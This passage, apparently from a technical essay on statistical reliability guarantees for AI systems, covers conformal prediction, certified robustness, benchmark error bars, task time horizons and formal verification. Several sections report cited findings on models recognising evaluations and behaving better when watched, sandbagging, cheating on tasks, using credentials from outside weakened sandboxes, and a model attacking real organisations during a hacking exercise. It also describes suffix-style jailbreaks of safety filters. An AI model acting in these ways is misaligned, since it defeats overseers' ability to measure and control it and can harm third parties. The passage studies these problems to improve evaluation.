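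GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people when it judged every comparison in a set from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The new arrangement, even with the much smaller Mistral-7B among the judges, guaranteed more than 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the comparisons. The guarantee has a confidence level, so the size of the calibration set matters. For example, if a judge accepts 500 calibration comparisons, it can disagree with people on at most 88 of them and still support a claim of 80% agreement at 90% confidence.

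A system can also withhold part of an answer. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) split solutions to mathematical problems into separate claims and recorded which claims depended on which. They then used a conformal threshold to decide which claims to delete. The remaining claims had to be both correct and properly supported, since a later step may rely on a deleted one. The method achieved this for 90% of the solutions while keeping at least 80% of the original claims. As in basic conformal prediction, the guarantee is an average over calibration sets.

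In both studies, the gain in reliability comes with a drawback, and a user needs to see figures for both. For example, if a judge declines a fifth of its comparisons, somebody else has to make them.

A chatbot can also give reliable answers but be of little use to customers whose questions it usually declines. If it answers 95% of English messages and 20% of Spanish ones, Spanish speakers will find the service poor even if its error rate is the same in both languages.

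### A guarantee against small changes

All of these methods assume that inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs, but an attacker can choose inputs that break this assumption. For example, changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake one object for another. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to rule out such mistakes for changes up to a certain size.

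They replace the original classifier with a vote. The program makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and classifies them all. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that would win if the number of copies were unlimited. Since nobody can run an unlimited number, the program first uses a small batch to guess the winner. It then uses a fresh, larger batch to calculate a lower confidence bound, p, on the winner's share of the vote. If p is above one half, the certified radius is

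R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Otherwise the program declines to answer.

The formula works because the noise changes the image far more than a small attack does. A small attack shifts the whole distribution of noisy copies, but the new distribution still largely overlaps the old one. In the worst case, a shift of size r lowers the winning class's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), so that class keeps its majority until r reaches R.

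Suppose the noise level σ is 0.5 and the model assigns 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies to the same class. At 99.9% confidence, that class's true share is at least 98.9%, so the certified radius R is about 1.15. If all 100,000 copies agree, R is about 1.9, and a million copies that all agreed would only raise it to 2.2.

These radii are distances between images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with each value between 0 and 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 values. Within a radius of 1.15, an attacker can change all of them by about three quarters of one brightness level out of 256, or change a single value from 0 to 1 and the others only very slightly. A sticker on a road sign changes the image by far more than this.

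The certificate establishes that no change to this image within the radius can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The 99.9% confidence covers only the randomness of the noise. The answer may still be wrong, since a classifier can consistently label a cat as a dog. The certificate doesn't cover the original classifier without the vote, or changes such as rotating the image, which can have a large effect on the pixels. In use, the program also has to estimate the vote from a limited number of copies, which adds a small chance of error.

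Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and can certify at a given radius. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by using an image generator to remove most of the noise before classifying each copy.

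Certificates for language models usually cover attacks that add or change up to a set number of words, because text has no natural equivalent of a small change in a pixel's brightness. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, considered attackers who add a string of nonsense to the end of a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. Their program deletes the last word or piece of a word, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, and runs the filter on every version. If the added string is within the limit, one version is the original request, so the program catches the altered request whenever the filter would have caught the original. The extra checks also increase the chance of blocking a harmless request by mistake.

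### Error bars on benchmark scores

Most published figures for AI models are benchmark scores with no statistical guarantee. A score is an average over a sample of questions, so it has a margin of error. If a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about ±3.5 percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences that companies advertise.

A margin of error that assumes benchmark questions are independent can be too small. Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage of text, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for this can make the margin more than three times as wide. Comparing two models question by question often narrows the margin on the difference between their scores, because the same questions tend to be hard for both and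 much of the noise cancels out.

The usual formula also relies on the bell curve, which suits large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that the formula understates uncertainty in small benchmarks, which are becoming more common as tasks get longer and more expensive to build.

Running each question several times doesn't solve the problem, because the repeats are not independent tests and can add little information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that a GPT-5 agent attempting tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. The result varied between runs only on the remaining third.

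### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can be before the model's success rate falls to a given level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced this measure, found that the time horizon for 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The length is the time that a skilled person needs, not the time that the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that contractors with about five years' experience on average do most of the tasks first, in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of the form

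P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

where t is the length of the task, T is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR reads the lengths for 50% and 80% success off this curve.

| Model | 50% success | 80% success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (December 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 11 |
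| Claude Mythos Preview (May 2026) | About 16 hours | About 4 hours | 4 |

The GPT-5 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, and the Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For Mythos Preview, Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* gives the 50% figure, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the 80% figure.

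Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the length of tasks that the models could complete with 50% success doubled, but the length at 80% success rose by two minutes. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, task length grew roughly threefold at 50% success and ninefold at 80%. The comparison is rough because METR enlarged its set of tasks and corrected a calculation error between the earlier and later measurements.

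Most reliability requirements are much stricter than 80%. If METR's curve held at 99%, GPT-5 could complete tasks of about 29 seconds, Opus 4.5 about 7 seconds and Mythos Preview about 10 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% figures because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. Under the zero-failure rule, showing 99% success at 95% confidence requires a model to pass all of 299 valid tasks of roughly the same length.

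The curve may also be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 lie in this flat stretch, where a slight change in a model's ability can greatly change its horizon. The calculation for 99% has to cross the same stretch, so those three lengths are only illustrations.

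METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow similarly, because the trends at 50% and 80% are alike. Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, replies that there are no data for 95% or 99%, and that a 50% success rate is a low bar. The two positions are compatible, because the horizon at 99% can double as fast as the one at 50% and still be years behind it.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning that it completes half of the tasks that take a person that long. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly everything in the test. A reliability statement would use the lower end: with 97.5% confidence, the model completes at least half of the tasks that take a person 5.3 hours. METR considers its measurements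 above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

In November 2026, METR published a new assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the assessment uses longer tasks and estimates that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete work that would take a person about a working week, with that length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The same models still did worse than people on open-ended work that requires judgement.

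Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed tasks from the company's own researchers. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

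Naam calculates from such data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tools and impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's chart would give figures 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by the time its contractors take. They start without knowing the project, and a specialist who knows it might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times, which is consistent with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks. At OpenAI, too, the task length for 50% success is roughly ten times the length for 80%.

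### Quantum machine learning

In quantum machine learning, an ordinary program adjusts the gates of a quantum circuit until its outputs fit a set of examples. Held-out tests and conformal prediction work for these circuits too, because neither method depends on the model's internals. *Quantum Conformal Prediction for Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Quantum Machine Learning* (Park and Simeone, 2023) shows that the coverage guarantee holds for any number of shots, even on noisy hardware.

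The counting argument still works even though the model's scores are now themselves uncertain, because the calibration cases and the new case are uncertain in the same way. If the user estimates an output's probability p from S shots, the estimate has a variance of p(1 − p)/S. With 1,000 shots and a true probability of 50%, the estimate will typically be 1.6 percentage points too high or too low. This noise makes the sets larger but does not make them less reliable. The argument no longer applies if a company calibrates with 10,000 shots per case and later uses 100 to save money.

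Catak and colleagues point out that this technical uncertainty is usually negligible in ordinary AI, but in a quantum model a measure of calibration can depend on the number of shots. The field has few guarantees so far. When Kempkes, Spiegelberg and colleagues wrote *Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits* (2025), they knew of only one earlier work that offered guarantees for individual predictions.

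Many versions of a quantum circuit may fit the training examples equally well but give different predictions for a new input, in which case the examples don't determine the answer. Training all those versions to compare them would take a lot of computation. Kempkes and colleagues instead measured how far they could adjust one trained circuit without spoiling its fit, and how much its prediction changed as a result. On a small set of flower measurements, this score had a correlation of 0.86 with how much the predictions of 20 trained circuits actually differed, and in their simulations it remained useful with moderate shot noise. A high score is a reason to distrust a prediction, but it doesn't give an upper limit on the error.

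Hardware drift is harder to handle than shot noise because the machine behaves differently on new cases than it did during calibration. The obvious remedy is to recalibrate whenever the machine changes. For an average coverage of 99.9%, each recalibration takes at least 999 cases, or about a million shots at 1,000 shots per case.

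## When an AI system is tested in one setting and used in another

Held-out tests and conformal methods work only if a system meets the same kinds of input in use as in testing, and responds to them in the same way. In the terms of the failure-rate formula, P(x), how often each input comes up, and F(x), the system's chance of failing on it, must both be the same in the two settings. The billing chatbot could break that rule in four ways:

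| Situation | Premise that fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distribution shift | Each input is as common in use as in the test | Customers start asking about a new kind of account |
| An attacker | Inputs arrive by chance | A fraudster tries different wordings until one produces a refund |
| Test recognition | The system treats an input the same way in a test and in use | The chatbot follows the refund rules more strictly when a conversation looks artificial |
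| A change after testing | The system in use is the one that passed the test | The company lets the chatbot remember earlier conversations |

### A clean record on the wrong questions

Suppose the chatbot handles 3,000 test conversations without a failure, which puts its failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Only three of the conversations concern prepaid accounts, because few customers have one. The company then advertises these accounts heavily, and soon 30% of conversations are about them.

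The test contains almost no evidence about prepaid accounts, because a chatbot that got 63% of prepaid conversations wrong would still have a 5% chance of handling three of them correctly. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is therefore 30% of 63%, or 19%, which is 190 times the original figure. If the test had contained no prepaid conversations, the limit would be about 30%.

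The company could reweight its results, as in importance sampling. Prepaid conversations are 300 times as common as before, so each gets a weight of 300. The weighted average is a fair estimate for the new mix, but it depends almost entirely on three conversations, and one failure among them would have raised the estimate from zero to 10%. Reweighting also requires the company to know the new mix, and it provides no evidence about inputs the test left out.

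Small shifts do much less damage. If no input becomes more than twice as common, the failure rate can at most double.

Testing on a sample of recent real conversations avoids the need for the weights. But a new product has no such conversations yet, and a trial with early users may not resemble later use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a trial doesn't account for changes over time, and that people may use models in new ways.

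### When someone is looking for a failure

An attacker can choose the inputs, so the average failure rate over ordinary customers' messages is the wrong figure to rely on. A fraudster might get a refund by typing a string of symbols that no honest customer would ever type. The probability P(x) of that string is practically zero, so the failure adds almost nothing to the average.

One alternative is a worst-case claim that the system doesn't fail on *any* input in a stated set. The certificates for images are worst-case claims that cover every change up to a certain size. Nobody can check everything an attacker might type to a chatbot, so developers more often measure how much effort an attack takes. An attack-budget claim gives an upper limit on the chance that an attacker succeeds with a given level of access and a given number of attempts, hours or dollars.

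The claim has to state how many attempts an attacker gets, because even an attack that rarely works is likely to succeed if repeated enough times. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan, in which attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If each attempt on Argon had an independent 2.3% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding within 30 attempts and a 90% chance within 100. If the 2.3% instead comes from a few attacks that always work, an attacker who knows one of them needs only one attempt.

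Time is another possible measure. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time the institute's experts took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The experts could still bypass every system they tested in some way, and a few hours of expert work is not much for a criminal group.

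To attach a confidence level to such a claim, developers would have to treat the attackers as the sample. If 59 teams each spent ten hours on a system and all failed, the zero-failure rule would support 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of similar teams would succeed in ten hours. Still, up to about 50 of 1,000 such teams could succeed, and if even one published its method, others could use it.

Attack results can't be converted into failure rates for ordinary use either. OpenAI uses AI agents with a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour in its models. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that what the agents find depends on their access and resources, and doesn't show how often the problems occur in use.

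### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so F depends on the setting. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

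If a model like this passed 3,000 tests, only 120 of them would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect it is being tested. From those 120, testers could say with 95% confidence that its failure rate when unsuspecting is at most 2.5%, compared with 0.1% for the whole set. Even the 2.5% assumes that testers can tell when a model is suspicious. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe.

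A model can suspect it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic tried to measure how often models do act on it, using tools that read their internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that these tools linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much, and a reader would need both estimates to correct the test results.

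One small experiment suggests that awareness of being tested can make a model look better than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line to the prompt identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The added line reduced cheating by Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but stricter safeguards, from 34% of runs to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a more ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

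At OpenAI, by contrast, six models all did better in real use than in a safety test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared the models' results on the test, which measured whether agents respect warnings, with their behavior in similar situations from real use of Codex, the company's programming tool.

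The likely reason is that the models misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but that naming the right purpose raised the success rate substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

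Test recognition can raise or lower a model's score, so subtracting a standard allowance for it can't correct the score. In tests of dangerous abilities, a low score may be misleading. Anthropic warns that a model could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

More realistic tests should help, and Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and realistic infrastructure. But OpenAI warns, according to Infobae, that a model can recognise even a simulation based on real conversations if the simulated tools give inconsistent replies. Newer models may also recognise test scenarios that earlier models did not.

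Researchers can also suppress patterns inside the model that are linked to recognising tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic did this in the 2025 model, after finding patterns that represented concepts such as "fake or suspicious content". The model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. This is direct evidence that recognising tests improved the model's results. The experiment doesn't give an upper limit on misbehaviour in use, because researchers can only suppress the patterns they have found, and doing so may affect other behaviour too.

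Models also make the opposite mistake and take real situations for tests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for that rate is 10% to 36%. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

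Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model believes the situation isn't real. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from better recognition of tests.

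### Comparing 3.1%, 3.3% and 39%

In November 2026, Anthropic published how often its models misbehaved by using credentials or files from outside a sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from other systems. It had deliberately weakened the sandbox for the test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives rates of 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, from more than 1,800 scenarios.

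If each model attempted 1,800 independent scenarios once, the 95% intervals would be:

| Model | Reported rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 2.4% to 4.0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 2.5% to 4.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 37% to 41% |

The first two models are indistinguishable. Anthropic would need about 120,000 independent scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 percentage points between them. A few dozen scenarios per model would be enough to distinguish either one from Mythos 5.

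The scenarios may not be independent. If they were variations on 60 basic situations, and each model did nearly the same thing in every variation of a situation, the margin on the 3.1% would be more than four points, though the fall from 39% would still be clear. Readers therefore need to know how many distinct situations there were, how many times each model attempted them and whether all the models were given the same ones. Results for each scenario would also let readers compare the models scenario by scenario.

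None of these intervals accounts for the models recognising that they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance, but the sample can't show how much of it would carry over to real use. The rates also don't apply to ordinary work, because the models could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping.

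Another comparison uses a much smaller sample. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat. Fakti.bg gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, across 25 scenarios. Even a model that never cheated in 25 independent scenarios could, at 95% confidence, cheat in up to 11% of similar ones. The gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is convincing, but the order of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 could easily change with a different set of 25 scenarios.

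### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A model may have no failures on a test of 1,000 questions and still fail many times across a billion. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict such failures from the questions that came closest to causing one. A model that refuses to explain how to make chlorine gas may still have a small chance of explaining it each time someone asks. Jones and colleagues call this chance the question's elicitation probability. Researchers can measure it by asking the same question many times, or calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of a particular answer.

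Most of the risk comes from a few questions with unusually high elicitation probabilities. Write q(n) for the level that only 1 question in n reaches. The method assumes that, for large n,

−log q(n) = C · n⁻ᵏ

and estimates C and k from the ten riskiest questions in the test. Suppose that 1 question in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the instructions, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in n, then 1 question in 10,000 has a chance of at least about 1 in 460, and 1 in 100,000 has a chance of about 1 in 60.

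To test this, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 questions and compared them with the riskiest question among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of extrapolating from the highest ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The new method also better predicted when different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

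The forecasts assume that the tail of the distribution continues in the same pattern beyond the sample. There are mathematical reasons to expect this in many cases, but a hidden trigger would make the assumption false. If a model behaves perfectly except when a message contains one particular phrase, which appears once in a million messages, the riskiest of 1,000 ordinary questions won't reveal the problem. The forecasts also assume that questions in use come from the same distribution as the test questions. Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase and did not give uncertainty ranges for them, so the forecasts can't yet support a reliability statement with a confidence level.

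Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a narrower problem, how to estimate the chance that a small language model will produce one particular word or word fragment on prompts from an artificial distribution, when that chance is too small to measure by ordinary sampling. One method searched for prompts that produced the rare output and used importance sampling to correct for the search. The other fitted a distribution to the model's internal scores on ordinary prompts and extrapolated into the tail. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling can miss ways of producing the output that the search never finds, and the extrapolation is wrong if the tail has a different shape from the rest of the distribution.

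Finding realistic examples of rare behaviour is still difficult. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating typical responses in which a model shows a chosen behaviour. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behaviour appears and then trains a copy of the model on those examples. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses, the baseline needs about a million samples to find each example.

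### When the system changes after the test

A product can keep its name while the model behind it changes. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the version the UK institute had tested before. Two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much by chance about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of a change because no model had completed that simulation before.

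Testers may also get a version that the public never uses. thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. Testing a more capable version errs on the side of caution when the claim is that the released model is not too capable, but the released model could behave better or worse than the one tested.

Tools, memory and computing limits can matter as much as the model. The UK institute limited some of its hacking tests to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text), although it has used up to 100 million in others. Shah (2026), in *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, explains that the limit makes models easier to compare but understates what they can do with more tokens. If the billing chatbot is given a memory that lasts between conversations, tests that start every conversation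 with an empty memory cover only each customer's first conversation.

Retesting from scratch after every change would take another 2,995 clean conversations each time. A comparison can be cheaper, because the new version's failure rate is at most

old failure rate + share of inputs on which the two versions differ

If the company runs both versions on the same 3,000 messages and finds no difference, the share of messages on which they differ is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. Adding this to an old limit of 0.1% on the error rate gives a new limit of 0.2%, at 90% confidence by the union bound. The company doesn't need to know the right answers, because it only checks whether the two versions gave the same one. But language models seldom use the same words twice, so somebody has to decide which differences matter.

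Because Anthropic releases models frequently, it describes how each new model affects its previous argument about risk. thezvi likes this approach but worries that Anthropic could keep using an argument that is no longer credible, because reviewers can dismiss every change as small. If each update had a 2% chance of invalidating the argument, there would be a 33% chance that at least one of 20 updates did so.

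### Watching the system in use

Monitoring a system after release avoids several of these problems because it shows how the current version handles real inputs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that developers and regulators should rely less on pre-release tests and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

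Monitoring also produces far more data than any test. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 took some unwanted actions to try to finish users' tasks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. Even at that low rate, a billion responses could include up to 100,000 such actions. The rate also covers only the actions that the monitors noticed.

AI systems may become harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from the UK institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

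Even a good monitor usually detects a new kind of failure only after it has happened. If the billing chatbot starts failing in 1 conversation in 1,000 and the monitor catches half of the failures, the first alarm comes, on average, after 2,000 conversations and two failures. That is too late if a single failure could be catastrophic.

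## Guarantees that rest on proof and a model of the world

A proof can cover every input in advance, while tests only sample the inputs a system will meet. For example, a few lines of code might block any refund larger than the disputed bill. If both amounts are 64-bit numbers, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years. A short proof can show that the code never approves a refund larger than the bill, whatever the amounts are. Engineers call this method formal verification. The proof needs no confidence level or assumption about how often each input comes up.

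Customers could still get the wrong refunds for reasons the theorem doesn't cover. The specification limits each refund but not their total, so the chatbot could refund the same bill twice. The database may record a $50 bill as $500. A memory fault may change the amount after the code has approved it. The program that checked the proof may have had a bug that let it accept a false step.

The proof checker is usually the smallest of these worries. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, so nobody can read it all. A small program, the kernel, checks every step, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages. Separately written programs can share mistakes,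 as the missile-interceptor experiment showed, but a false proof would have to exploit the same mistake in every version to pass them all.

Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says, so they can tell whether Lean checked the right statement, but nobody has an equally precise statement of "gives good advice about bills".

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending proof from programs to what AI systems do in the world. The approach has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

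They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | Some levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 1: a trained black-box simulator; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited; 4: models proved consistent with the laws of physics | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
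| Specification | 0: none | 2: written rules that a black-box AI interprets; 3: formal rules for a few simple properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 2: standard tests; 4: automated attacks; 8: a search that shows how much it has left uncovered; 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof that people can read |

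Dalrymple and colleagues think that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, which rules out ordinary testing.

One way to bound the probability of harm is to give every state in the world model a risk score. No score may be negative, every harmful state must score at least 1, and from any state the expected score at the next step must be no higher than the current score. The probability of ever reaching a harmful state is then at most the starting score. Sequential testing relies on the same reasoning about fair bets.

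### A guarantee of one in a million

Suppose an AI controller vents a chemical tank after every batch. The pressure starts at level 1, the batch ends when the pressure reaches 0, and the tank bursts at level 7. In the world model, each minute the pressure rises by one level with probability at most 1/11, and otherwise falls by one.

Give level 7 a score of 1, level 6 a score of 1/10, and so on down to level 1, which scores one in a million. A rise multiplies the score by ten and a fall divides it by ten, so each minute multiplies it on average by at most

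1/11 × 10 + 10/11 × 1/10 = 1

The score is never expected to rise, so within the model the tank bursts in at most 1 batch in a million.

The engineers need data to justify the figure of 1/11. Suppose they record the tank for 10,000 minutes, about a week, and the pressure rises in 8% of them. If the minutes are independent, the true probability of a rise is below 8.5% at 95% confidence, which is less than 1/11, or 9.1%. After a week, the engineers can therefore claim a burst rate below one in a million at 95% confidence, whereas testing the tank directly would take 3 million batches without a burst to support the same claim.

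The claim is sensitive to that figure. If the true probability of the pressure rising is 1/6, the tank bursts in about 51 batches in a million. If it is 1/3, the tank bursts in 1 batch in 127.

The model may also leave something out. Suppose that in 1 batch in 10,000 the vent gets blocked and the pressure climbs until the tank bursts. The failure rate is then at most

P(burst while the model holds) + P(model fails) = 1/1,000,000 + 1/10,000 ≈ 1/9,900

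This is about 100 times the proved figure. A stronger proof would barely change it, for the same reason that the chance of a flaw in an argument can be much larger than the tiny risk the argument estimates. The week of records covers about 8,400 batches, with a 43% chance that the vent was never blocked.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a version of this guarantee for systems that run for a long time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is perfectly safe within the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls as n grows, just as an agent's chance of finishing a task falls with the number of steps.

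*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) tested certificates that a program calculates from logs. One experiment used a simulated grid simple enough for the researchers to calculate the exact risk. A "shield" blocked dangerous moves, and the certificate gave an upper limit on the risk over 16 steps, whichever controller proposed the moves. The limit was 18.9% with 3,000 logged episodes and 2.3% with 120,000, which is still far above one in a million, even for such a simple grid. The limits were stated with 95% confidence, and the true risk did not exceed them in any of the 100 sets of logs at each size tested.

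### Safeguarded AI changes course

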